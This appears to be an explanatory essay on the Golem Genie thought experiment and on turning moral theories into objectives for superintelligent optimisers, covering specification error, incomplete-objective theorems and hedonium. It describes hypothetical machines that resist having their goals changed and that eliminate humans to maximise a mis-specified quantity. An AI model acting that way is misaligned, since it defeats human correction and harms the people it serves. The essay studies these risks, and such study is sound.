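# Giving an unstoppable machine one moral theory to enforce across the universe

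## The thought experiment and how it is run

The Golem Genie is a thought experiment about an overwhelmingly powerful being that takes one moral theory and enforces it, to the letter, throughout the universe. The genie stands for a machine far more capable than people. A moral theory is a general account of which outcomes are good or which acts are right, such as utilitarianism or the ethics of Immanuel Kant. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, used the genie to suggest that nobody has yet found a moral theory fit to be enforced this way. They wrote the chapter at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that studies the dangers of such machines.

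### What the genie demands

The genie appears to one person and says it will return in fifty years, when that person must give it a consistent set of moral principles covering every possible situation. The genie will then enforce those principles without exception until the end of time, even when they conflict with desires it had before, and nobody will be able to change them. If the person has no principles to offer, the genie will permanently adopt the first logically coherent theory that anyone states to it. If the person offers hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the genie will fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel bliss.

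A commentary at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies compares these terms to the situation of people who expect very capable machines. The fifty years correspond to the time left before such machines arrive, and the default clause to other developers, naive or malicious, who will pick a goal if nobody better does. The commentator likes the scenario but warns that a vivid story can hide sloppy reasoning, and so spells out the argument behind it. The argument is that people are probably doomed if something vastly more powerful than them has goals that undermine theirs, and that advanced AI will probably be that powerful and have such goals. The genie scenario addresses only the claim about goals, and it assumes a hopeful case in which the builders mean well and turn to a moral theory. They need a theory because "give it our goals" is hopelessly ambiguous. People's goals conflict,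 and some people's are violent.

Because amendments are banned, no one can correct the genie partway through. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, pointed out in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) that people normally get what they want by feedback. They compare intermediate results with what they expected and turn back before it is too late. He wrote that he would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over.

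The thought experiment stipulates that the machine's goal will not change. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), gave a reason to expect this of real machines too. A machine with one clear top goal judges every option by that goal, including the option of replacing it. A machine that aims at X will usually bring about less X if it switches to aiming at Y, so it will not choose to switch, and it has reason to stop others from changing its goal.

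### Superpower and literalness

Muehlhauser and Helm attribute the expected trouble to two properties of the genie, superpower and literalness. Superpower means that the genie can reshape matter by highly efficient methods that people would not expect. Literalness means that it follows its instructions as stated, without the common sense that people bring to them.

Superpower matters because a theory's faults are harder to see when whoever applies it has little power. Wiener made the point more generally when he wrote that "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly." A health minister who believed that only pleasure counts would build clinics and shorten waiting lists, since those are the options a minister has, and the theory would look harmless. A machine that could rebuild brains, or do without them, would have options that the minister never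 had to rule out.

Explaining the machine's literalness requires two more terms. An objective is the precisely stated quantity or condition that a machine pursues. Muehlhauser and Helm have in mind a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every state of the world, and the machine acts to make that value as high as it can. A specification error is a gap between the objective as stated and what the people who wrote it meant or wanted. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* gives the example of "maximize human happiness". Philosophers and scientists have failed for centuries to explain exactly what this simple-sounding phrase means, so a programmer would have to put something definite in its place, and the machine would pursue whatever the programmer chose.

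The two texts describe literalness differently. In the chapter, the genie "recognizes only precise specifications", which suggests that it cannot work out what anyone meant. MIRI writes that a machine will decide by the mechanisms its designers gave it, not by the hopes they had. Such a machine might understand those hopes perfectly well, but the understanding would not affect its choices, because nothing in its objective refers to them. MIRI's version is easier to defend for a very capable system, though critics who have learning machines in mind attack both.

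Neither superpower nor literalness would do much harm alone. Muehlhauser and Helm mention a golem that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The golem is literal but has no superpower, so the household loses only a dish. A being with superpower and plenty of common sense might be an excellent servant.

### Outcomes and acts

Some moral theories are rankings of outcomes, in which, for example, a world with less pain is better than a world with more. Others are about which acts are right or wrong. Under many deontological theories (theories of duty, of which Kant's is the best known), it is wrong to kill an innocent person even when the killing would lead to a better outcome. Utilitarianism combines the two, because under it the right act is the one that leads to the best outcome.

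A ranking of outcomes can be written as a utility function over states of the world with almost no change. A duty is harder to convert, because it tells an agent what to do and may not specify which world is best. The thought experiment obscures this difficulty because its genie "enforces principles", and a principle can be either a ranking or a duty. The machine that the genie represents maximises a quantity, so somebody has to express the duty as a quantity first, and doing so may introduce faults that the duty did not have.

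### Why "optimiser" and not "intelligence"

Muehlhauser and Helm use the term "machine superoptimizer" instead of the usual "superintelligence". An optimiser is a system that selects whatever actions best achieve its goal, and nobody can stop the one in the thought experiment.

Muehlhauser and Helm object to the word "intelligence" because it has flattering associations. They cite psychological studies in which laypeople link intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and its absence with being dishonest or unreliable. The associations vary by culture but are positive nearly everywhere. Chinese respondents tend to include modesty and perseverance, and African respondents tend to stress social skill. Muehlhauser and Helm partly attribute this to the affect heuristic, the habit of drawing conclusions from one's feelings. People like intelligence, so they assume that more of it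 brings more of everything else they like. Specialists make this assumption too. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall offered the lower crime rates of people with high IQs as partial evidence that machines may turn out more moral than their makers.

"Optimisation power" means only skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, across many kinds of environment. Suppose a machine with this skill has the goal of maximising the number of paperclips. It need not be honest while it makes them, decide at some point that there are enough, or listen to a moral argument against making them. It also need not be conscious.

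Muehlhauser posted *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'* online for comment before the chapter came out. Commenters mostly approved of the new word, though one found it over the top. They liked the genie less. One called it forced, arguing that a fairy tale is unnecessary for people who understand the optimiser and won't help anyone else.

### Great capability without good goals

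The choice of word rests on an assumption called the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that an agent's intelligence sets almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. A final goal is what an agent aims at for its own sake. "Orthogonal" comes from geometry, where it describes axes at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses "final goal" rather than "ethics" because to speak of a machine's ethics is already to picture it as a kind of person.

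The case for the thesis rests largely on what one means by intelligence. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog essay, explains that if intelligence is skill in finding means to ends, it doesn't guarantee what those ends will be. According to the essay, people expect wisdom and benevolence to come with intelligence because that is how they picture an intelligent human being.

That is a fair argument about the definition, but an opponent can reply that if there are moral truths, and if recognizing one is enough to motivate a rational mind, then a sufficiently capable machine might abandon a bad goal by itself. Bostrom partly agreed in a 2003 paper. He wrote that if ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, a superintelligence should be better at it than people are. Yet he still thought everything depended on the goal it started with, since being good at ethics is different from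 acting on it.

The genie case does not depend on the thesis, because the genie has promised to enforce whatever theory it receives, regardless of its own opinions. The thesis is needed for the further claim that real machines would be like the genie.

### Older versions of the warning

The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* retells the best-known golem legend, in which Rabbi Judah Löw of Prague makes a clay figure and brings it to life by putting a slip of paper bearing God's name in its mouth. Every Friday evening he takes the slip out so that the golem will rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets. In some versions the golem then goes on a rampage until the rabbi gets the slip and the golem falls to pieces. The historian Gershom Scholem had this story in mind when he named a computer "Golem Aleph", golem number one. This kind of golem is much safer than the Golem Genie because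 the slip of paper works as an off switch.

Wiener preferred "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple use a magic talisman to wish for £200, and they receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Wiener concluded that magic grants what people ask for, not what they should have asked for, and he expected the same of machines. In his military example, a machine programmed to win a war game will pursue victory at any cost, including the extermination of its own side, unless the definition of victory includes survival.

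Minsky (1984), one of the founders of AI research, cited the same story in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, and Muehlhauser and Helm quote a version of the passage at length in their notes. Minsky warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more they expose themselves to accidents, and that they may learn too late that the servant misread their goals. He added a second, less common worry, that people deceive themselves when they think they know what they want and just cannot express it clearly. They may have no clear wish to express, and in that case no amount of care in drafting will get it across.

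In 2003, Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose well-meaning designers make a mistake in its goal system. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example is deliberately silly, and it is now so famous that it can mislead. Because nobody wants a universe of paperclips, choosing a better goal can seem an obvious remedy. In the same passage, Bostrom described a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that people might now judge desirable but that has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. Muehlhauser and Helm's exercise explores this second kind of failure by replacing the paperclips with goals that serious people have defended as the whole of morality.

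### The moral theory merry-go-round

To explain why they expect such goals to fail, Muehlhauser and Helm begin with an analogy from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers long held that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which a person has a justified true belief but still does not seem to know. For example, someone might read the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Other philosophers repaired the definition, critics found new counterexamples, and the cycle went on long enough that Brian Weatherson named it the "analysis of knowledge merry go round".

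In ethics too, philosophers propose theories and others raise counterexamples. Hedonistic utilitarianism implies that a person ought to plug into a machine that supplies nothing but pleasant experiences. A strict theory of duty might imply that someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought not to stop and save the victim of a car crash on the way. Philosophers have met more sophisticated theories with more sophisticated counterexamples. Muehlhauser and Helm take no position on whether there is a moral truth. They use the record of counterexamples as an "intuition pump", Daniel Dennett's name for a story built to draw out a judgement. Here the judgement is that no known moral theory would produce a universe people want if it were enforced everywhere.

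In ordinary life, people can keep a moral theory despite its counterexamples, because these are rare and adherents quietly ignore the theory when one arises. The genie makes no exceptions, so it follows the theory in every such case. An optimiser is worse because it doesn't wait for these cases to arise. It searches for the state of the world that scores highest under the theory, and the highest-scoring states tend to be strange ones that nobody considered when devising the theory.

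The analogy is limited, however, because the list of counterexamples does not by itself show that universal enforcement would be a catastrophe. If promises always outranked rescues, more people would die by the roadside, but the universe would otherwise be much like this one, and not everything people care about would be lost. Showing that enforcement would be catastrophic requires working out, case by case, what an optimiser would do.

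### The steps of the test

At the end of their survey, Muehlhauser and Helm invite readers to run other theories through the "machine superoptimizer test", keeping the machine's superpower and literalness in mind. They give no procedure, so the method below follows the pattern of their own cases.

1. Choose a moral theory.
2. State it as an objective, precisely enough that a machine could pursue it with no help from common sense.
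3. Find what scores highest on that objective for something that can rearrange matter at will.
4. Compare the result with what the theory's authors wanted.
5. If the two differ, locate the fault.

An invented theory illustrates the steps. Suppose someone, thinking of libraries and curious children, proposes that knowledge is the only good thing. As an objective, this might become the total number of true beliefs in the universe. A belief that 4,817 is larger than 4,816 counts for as much as a belief in evolution and takes a smaller mind to hold. The optimiser therefore builds the smallest minds that can hold a true belief, fills each with trivial arithmetic, and makes as many as the available matter permits. Human beings use far more matter per true belief, so the optimiser eliminates them and uses their matter for more of these minds.

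The obvious suspect is the objective, since the author never meant to count beliefs and would now say that deep explanations are worth more than sums. When the test is run again with each belief weighted by how much it explains, the optimiser looks for the mind that needs the fewest resources to hold the deepest theory and copies it without end, so there are still no children. This second result suggests that wording the objective better will not be enough, and that a theory on which only knowledge matters has left something out. The author could also reply that the result is fine and onlookers are wrong to be squeamish, or that no real machine would behave this way.

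The third step is the shakiest. It asks people to predict the best plan of something that, by assumption, finds plans people would not expect. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot say exactly what a hedonistic machine would do. One of the readers of their draft objected that a machine with rivals would have to secure the galaxy before it filled any of it with happy minds. (The genie is unstoppable, so it can skip that stage.)

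The test can work without an exact prediction. Let *H* be the world the theory's proponents hoped for, *B* some bad world, and *U* the objective. If *U*(*B*) is greater than *U*(*H*), and the optimiser could bring about either, then it will not bring about *H*. It may not bring about *B* either, since some third world may score higher than both. To predict a bad outcome, one also needs a reason to think that whatever beats *H* will resemble *B*. Usually the reason is that the things people care about use resources in ways the objective does not reward.

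The fourth step works only if the people who devised a theory wanted something definite. If they didn't, there is no clear intention to compare the result with, and the test can only show how people react to it.

### Tested and untested theories

Muehlhauser and Helm run the test on a short list of moral theories and machine designs. The theories are hedonistic utilitarianism, negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimise suffering, and the view that what matters is the satisfaction of desires. They test hedonistic utilitarianism under two definitions of pleasure, one drawn from the neuroscience of the human brain and one that counts any reward signal in any kind of mind. The designs are machines that obey rules, placed either outside or inside the machine's goals, and machines that learn morality from examples. They argue that all of these are likely to end badly, except for one family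 of desire theories, built on what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected further. They base their own proposal on that family.

They also list thirteen theories that they had no space to test.

| Theory | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Rule utilitarianism | Follow the rules whose general adoption would do the most good |
| Motive utilitarianism | The best motives are those that do the most good |
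| Two-level utilitarianism | Live by simple rules, and calculate consequences only when choosing the rules or when they conflict |
| Prioritarianism | A benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is |
| Perfectionism | The good life develops the capacities central to human nature |
| Welfarist utilitarianism | Only the welfare of individuals makes an outcome good |
| Virtue consequentialism | A character trait is a virtue if it has good consequences |
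| Kantian consequentialism | Promote what Kant valued, rational agency above all |
| Global consequentialism | Judge acts, rules, motives and everything else by their consequences |
| Virtue theories | Act as a person of good character would |
| Contractarian theories | Follow the rules that people would agree to for mutual benefit |
| Kantian deontology | Act only on principles that everyone could follow |
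| Ross's prima facie duties | Weigh several basic duties, none of which always wins |

Unlike the last four, the first nine theories all judge by results of some kind, so it is fairly clear how to begin writing them as objectives. Muehlhauser and Helm say in a footnote that they believe Kantian deontology, like many other theories, would fail because of the machine's literalness and superpower. They do not work through the case, and they add that their sympathies in ethics lie with David Hume. They also concede that they cannot show that every theory yet conceived would lead to a universe nobody wants.

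## Stating a moral theory as a quantity to maximise

Turning a moral theory into an objective takes more work than it appears to. Philosophers can debate hedonistic utilitarianism without settling how much pleasure a bat feels, because nobody has to act on the number, but a machine would need it to maximise pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who warn that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine."

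Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a utility function can express any preferences among outcomes that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, they either favour one or treat the two as equally good. They are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always goes with preferring A to C. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have no best option for a machine to aim at.

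Completeness is the harder condition for a moral theory to meet. If a utilitarian has no view on whether a thousand contented fish outweigh one contented person, their ranking is incomplete, and the programmer has to decide how the two compare.

### A universe of 100 units

Suppose the universe contains 100 units of resources, which can only be turned into human lives or tiny minds with just enough machinery to feel something pleasant. A human life uses 1 unit and produces 0.5 units of pleasure. A tiny mind uses 0.01 units and produces 0.1 units of pleasure. Using a unit of resources for tiny minds therefore produces 10 units of pleasure, twenty times as much as using it for a human life.

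Using all the resources for humans supports 100 of them, with 50 units of pleasure in total, while using them all for tiny minds supports 10,000, with 1,000 units in total. A machine that maximises total pleasure therefore builds only tiny minds and does not keep even one human. The resources that support one human, who has 0.5 units of pleasure, could support a hundred tiny minds with 10 units between them, so keeping her would lower the total from 1,000 to 990.5.

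The figures are invented, but their exact values matter little. If something yields more pleasure per unit of resources than a human being does, the maximiser builds that instead of human beings.

### Five choices the theory leaves open

"Maximise pleasure" leads to 10,000 tiny minds only if the programmer also makes particular choices about what bears value, how to measure it, how to combine it across individuals, over what region and time to count it, and how to treat risk. Changing any one of these choices can change which universe is best.

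*What bears value.* The calculation above counted pleasure in any mind. If only human pleasure counts, the best universe contains 100 humans and no tiny minds, and it scores 50. (Someone must still define "pleasure" and "human", and both definitions bring trouble of their own.)

*Measurement.* Muehlhauser and Helm list comparing one individual's utility with another's among the unsolved problems for machines that judge by outcomes. In the 100-unit universe, the outcome depends on the figure of 0.1 for a tiny mind's pleasure. The break-even figure is 0.005, at which a hundred tiny minds yield exactly as much as one human. The maximiser builds only tiny minds if the figure is 0.0051 and only humans if it is 0.0049. A disagreement of about four per cent over how intensely a very simple mind feels would therefore decide whether there are any people. Nobody knows how to measure feeling that finely,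 or whether the question has an exact answer.

Each way of combining welfare across a population has its own odd results. For example, a machine that maximises average pleasure would choose humans, at 0.5 each, over tiny minds, at 0.1. But 100 humans would score no higher than one, because the average is the same. If extra resources would make that one person happier, the machine would give her all 100 units and create nobody else.

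Muehlhauser and Helm discuss only the observable universe and set infinite universes aside. This matters because if the universe already contains infinite pleasure, adding 1,000 units leaves the total infinite, and a simple sum no longer favours any action over another. Hibbard also avoids the mathematical problems of infinity by defining his machines over finite sets.

How a theory counts pleasure over time can change the optimum, even when everything is finite. Suppose each unit of resources can be used only once, and unused resources double every century. A machine that counts only the pleasure of the next hundred years builds its 10,000 tiny minds now. One that counts pleasure equally whenever it occurs will wait, since in a century it could build 20,000. If there is no final date, it never has a best time to start, because waiting another century is always better. Discounting future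 pleasure by more than half per century would make it build at once.

A theory that counts people's preferences must also specify when those preferences are measured. If it uses what people want after the machine has acted, the machine can score well by changing what they want. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another.

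Suppose the machine can have 1,000 units of pleasure for certain, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of 200,000 units and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected value of 2,000 units, so a machine that maximises expected pleasure takes it and probably ends up with a universe with no pleasure in it. If the objective counts no pleasure beyond 1,000 units, the gamble's expected value falls to 10 and the machine declines it.

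Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) note in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that where value has no upper limit, a machine can keep raising its expected score by putting nearly all the probability on worthless outcomes and a tiny probability on ever more valuable ones. They cite philosophers on both sides of the debate over such bets: Hayden Wilkinson, who argues that coherent values require accepting them, and Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson, who argue against him.

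A utilitarian will have firm views on some of these choices and none on others. So a test of "hedonistic utilitarianism" tests only one way of completing the theory, and a bad result for one version may not apply to the others.

### Why a single sum produces uniformity

The universe of tiny minds results partly from the arithmetic of maximising a quantity, though people who hear about it usually blame the idea that only pleasure matters.

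If the score is a plain sum, each unit of resources used on tiny minds adds 10 to it, whether it is the first unit or the hundredth. Because the return never falls, the genie puts all its resources into whatever yields the most per unit at the start. It therefore fills the universe with copies of one mind, an outcome Muehlhauser and Helm call tiling.

Adding more values to the sum does not prevent this. Suppose beauty counts as well as pleasure, and building a cathedral uses 1 unit of resources and contributes 3 units of beauty. If a unit of beauty counts as much as a unit of pleasure, the machine builds no cathedrals, because the same resources could produce 10 units of pleasure. If beauty counts four times as much, a cathedral scores 12 and the machine builds nothing else. Someone who thought a good universe contains both beauty and happy minds would get only one of them in either case.

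Variety appears when value diminishes, so that each further unit of something counts for less than the unit before. Suppose the objective is the square root of total human pleasure plus the square root of total tiny-mind pleasure. If humans receive *h* units of resources, the score is

√(0.5*h*) + √(10(100 − *h*)).

The score is highest when tiny minds receive twenty times as much as humans, because shifting a little more to either side would then gain nothing. Humans therefore receive 100/21 units, or about 4.8. Lives can't be divided, so the machine's best option is five humans and 9,500 tiny minds. This mix scores 32.40, against 31.62 for tiny minds alone, so the machine chooses it even though total pleasure falls from 1,000 to 952.5.

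Pleasure is still all that counts here, but maximising the objective no longer produces a uniform universe. The uniformity therefore came from linear addition as well as from the choice of pleasure.

The square root is a fragile protection, though. If tiny minds use only 0.0001 units each and still yield 0.1, the best share for humans drops to about 0.05 units. That isn't enough for one life, so the maximiser goes back to keeping none. The human share also depends on how the programmer draws the categories. With the original figures, dividing tiny minds into two equally efficient kinds, each with its own square root, lowers the human share to 100/41, or about 2.4 units. The protection also works only between categories, so within the human category the machine still looks for whatever counts as human and yields the most pleasure per unit.

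It also matters what the square root applies to. Suppose the programmer takes the square root of each individual's pleasure and adds up the results, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with little pleasure. A unit of resources then scores about 0.71 when spent on a human and about 31.6 when spent on tiny minds. The advantage of tiny minds grows from a factor of twenty to about forty-five, and the machine again builds only them.

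A hedonistic utilitarian has little reason to accept the square root, because on that theory a given amount of pleasure is equally good however much of the same kind already exists. Anyone who uses the square root is adding a moral claim about variety and would have to defend it.

### Values left out of the objective

Unlike the objectives discussed so far, an objective will often leave out something that was supposed to matter. Hibbard imagines a chief executive who tells a very capable machine to maximise profits without mentioning norms such as "do not kill". The machine follows those norms only where breaking them would reduce profits.

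The AI researcher Stuart Russell described the general pattern in a comment on the website Edge, quoted by the philosopher Neth (2026) in *Against Proxy Optimization*. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, Russell wrote, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

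Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the state of the world by *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People's true utility rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, determines which states are possible, and *C* also rises with every attribute, so all the attributes compete for the same limited resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine's objective includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*.

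If the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its floor. To see why, suppose one of the missing attributes is still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes. This would increase its score, so it had not yet settled.

Driving a neglected attribute to its floor need not be disastrous, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, but their second theorem shows when the loss becomes severe. Roughly, moving far enough from the present state in any direction must lead somewhere impossible or bad, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under those conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Diminishing value, with a few technical assumptions, guarantees the first condition. The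 same property kept five humans alive when the objective listed them, and it can make omitting them very harmful.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, and the other two can fall to zero, the machine ends with about 7.1 for each of the included attributes and a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rises for a while before it falls, so early results would have looked encouraging. The same thing happened whichever two attributes the objective included.

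### Where the theorem fails

Neth finds two weaknesses in the second theorem. The first is that it guarantees a loss only if some neglected attribute can fall far enough, and perhaps none can. In his example, true utility is the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for people who started with 3 of each but a small gain for people who started with 2 of each. The second weakness is that the theorem's condition rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Neth thinks this is implausible, since optimising the wrong thing can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

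He instead proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds if the objective omits some value that is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that value at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the incomplete objective must then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The condition requires only a ranking of worlds from better to worse, not exact amounts of utility, and it is plausible for values like friendship or freedom.

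Neth also describes a case in which omission does no harm. True utility is *x* + 2*y*, resources limit *x* + *y* to 5, and the objective includes only *y*. The machine puts everything into *y*, which also maximises true utility. Similarly, maximising the plain sum in the 100-unit universe leads to a universe without humans whether or not the sum includes human pleasure.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that stronger optimisation of an imperfect measure does not always make things worse. The effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes shared resources, so lowering one attribute always leaves more for the others, but real values sometimes support each other. If discoveries require curious and healthy researchers, a machine that maximises discoveries cannot gain by making the researchers ill. This protects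 the researchers only until the machine finds a way to make discoveries without them, and the assumption of superpower suggests that it would.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the loss. The machine could hold every attribute left out of its objective at its present level, but it would need to know which parts of the world people care about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard to arrange. Alternatively, people could keep replacing the machine's objective as circumstances change, but the Golem Genie does not allow this.

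A committed hedonist can accept all of this mathematics. The theorems concern objectives that omit attributes that matter, and the hedonist holds that only pleasure matters, so an objective of maximising pleasure omits nothing that does. The theorems cannot settle whether the hedonist is right about what matters.

### Objectives that mention everything

Listing every value would not be enough either. Cross and colleagues study objectives that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They prove that if some efficient outcome (one where no attribute can rise without another falling) is very bad by people's own standards, then some objective of this kind leads to it. In their example, a machine runs a restaurant, and some objectives that reward both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction still lead it to sacrifice satisfaction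 completely to serve more meals.

The same thing can happen in the 100-unit universe. Suppose the right objective is the sum of the two square roots, but the programmer mistakenly gives the tiny minds' square root ten times the weight. The formula still includes both kinds of pleasure, each with diminishing value, but the human share falls to about 0.05 units and there are no humans.

Cross and colleagues also show that, however closely an objective is required to match people's values across the possible states of the world, some objective meets the requirement and still leads to the worst state of all. They construct one by taking the true values and adding a narrow spike at that state, and admit that this objective is not very natural. They say that finding out how likely such objectives are would take assumptions about where objectives come from.

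A more ordinary mistake is to reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which doing this even slightly leads to very poor results. The machine earns a large reward for reaching the real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The faulty objective also gives it a twentieth of that reward for being at a stepping stone on the way, so its best policy under that objective is to stay there and collect the small reward for ever. A programmer could make this mistake by listing wealth as a good, when people want it mostly for what it buys.

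*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a companion paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), gives a lower bound on how much information a designer must put into a machine's objective to make it safe. It considers machines that know their environment well and pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, and the second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one is likely to be achievable. For a machine that writes and runs software, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes competence.

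The size of the estimate depends on the main theorem's strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so the machine can infer nothing about one outcome from learning that another is good. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes and giving every outcome in a group the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

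A moral theory is a claim that values generalise. If hedonism is true, a definition of pleasure and a rule for adding it up determine the value of every possible outcome, so the designer needs a page or two instead of billions of terabytes. That estimate is more worrying for people who think they value a long, irregular collection of things that no short principle captures.

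## Testing hedonistic utilitarianism

A hedonist's page or two of instructions has to begin with a definition of pleasure, and hedonism does not include one. According to *Hedonism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, believed that only pleasure and pain matter and that nothing else motivates people. A programmer could not learn from either claim what to look for in a brain or a computer.

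Muehlhauser and Helm try two definitions of pleasure, but their universe of tiny minds in bliss fits a third definition better, on which pleasure is a feeling and counts wherever it occurs. The machine would do something different under each definition, and a hedonist would object to only some of the results.

### Pleasure as a gloss on sensations

Muehlhauser and Helm base the human definition of pleasure on a 2009 review by the neuroscientists Aldridge and Berridge, who reported "an emerging consensus" that pleasure is not a sensation. On this account, the taste of sugar is a pattern of neural activity that is not pleasant in itself. It becomes pleasant when small regions called hedonic hotspots add further activity, which Aldridge and Berridge call a "pleasure gloss". Some of these hotspots are in the ventral pallidum, near the base of the forebrain.

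If the taste and its pleasantness depend on different neural activity, something with enough skill could attach the pleasantness to any sensation. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the machine might use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to make everything people feel as pleasant as possible. Burning a hand would feel as good as a warm bath, and nobody would want to pull the hand away. Or the machine might rebuild people's brains so that they get this pleasure from one experience it can easily provide, such as lying motionless on the ground. That seems to take fewer resources, because people who only lie on the ground need no houses, work or company.

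Muehlhauser and Helm stop there, but a maximiser would go further. The gloss occurs in brains, so the machine would score higher by keeping brains in tanks and using no resources on arms and legs. If the objective counts only hotspot activity, it would score higher still with hotspot tissue alone, which would be active without any sensation to gloss. The tissue would be human and the score enormous, but it is doubtful whether anyone in such a universe would enjoy anything.

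The review describes a consensus that was still forming in 2009, but much of the argument holds even if the details are wrong. If pleasure depends on some other circuit, or on activity spread across the whole brain, a programmer would describe that activity instead, and the machine would produce it as efficiently as possible. Muehlhauser and Helm need to assume only that some pattern of brain activity is enough for pleasure, whatever is happening in the person's life. Some philosophers would dispute this, because they think pleasure is an attitude and a person is always pleased *about* something. A machine using their definition would have to supply beliefs as well as feelings, but the beliefs could be false, and it could give everyone the same cheerful one.

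### Pleasure as a reward signal

The broader definition counts anything that functions as a reward signal. In machine learning, a reward is a number that a program receives after it acts and learns to increase. Muehlhauser and Helm group this with the brain's reward system, which works through the chemical messenger dopamine. Under this definition, they write, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its reward signal to the highest number it can.

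These "minds" may be no more than counters, since a memory register and a rule for adding one to it might satisfy the definition. If nothing limits the size of the number, the machine would do best to build one gigantic counter, because a register of *n* bits can hold any number up to 2^*n* − 1. Ten registers of 10 bits each can hold a total of 10,230, whereas a single register of 100 bits can hold more than 10^30. The machine would build trillions of small counters only if the objective capped the reward that any one mind can have.

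The definition works poorly even for human beings. In their chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm attribute desire to the dopamine system and pleasure to the brain's hedonic hotspots. Wanting and enjoying usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. A machine that maximised dopamine signals might therefore produce a world full of craving but with little pleasure.

A universe of counters is a disaster by the hedonist's own standards, since it may contain no pleasure. A hedonist who foresaw it would want the programmer to correct the faulty definition of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm observe that people dislike worlds in which pleasure is near its maximum, and infer that pleasure is not the only thing people value. That inference needs an example in which the pleasure is real. A universe of counters doesn't support it, because someone who values only pleasure would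 dislike that universe too.

### Hedonium

Suppose the programmer gets the definition right, and the machine counts all the pleasure that any mind actually feels. It will look for the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, named matter arranged this way "hedonium" and matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible "dolorium". Some writers say "utilitronium" instead of hedonium. According to *Hedonium*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, "utilitronium" can also mean matter arranged to produce whatever a theory regards as ultimately valuable.

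In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) says that a machine with this goal might first turn matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. It would run digital minds, programs that have experiences, on this computronium in states of euphoria. Then, to save resources, it would cut whatever the euphoria does not require.

Suppose the machine applies Bostrom's cuts to a simulation of a woman at her daughter's wedding, the happiest hour of her life. It deletes her memory, because it can produce the happiness directly without storing the twenty-five years that led up to it. It removes her sight and hearing, and with them the guests and the music. She has no decisions to make and nothing to say, so it removes planning and language too. Only the simulated reward circuitry remains, and the machine now simulates this more coarsely, leaving out the workings of individual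 neurons. It stores the results of repeated calculations in a table and looks them up. It may also let many minds share most of the machinery they run on.

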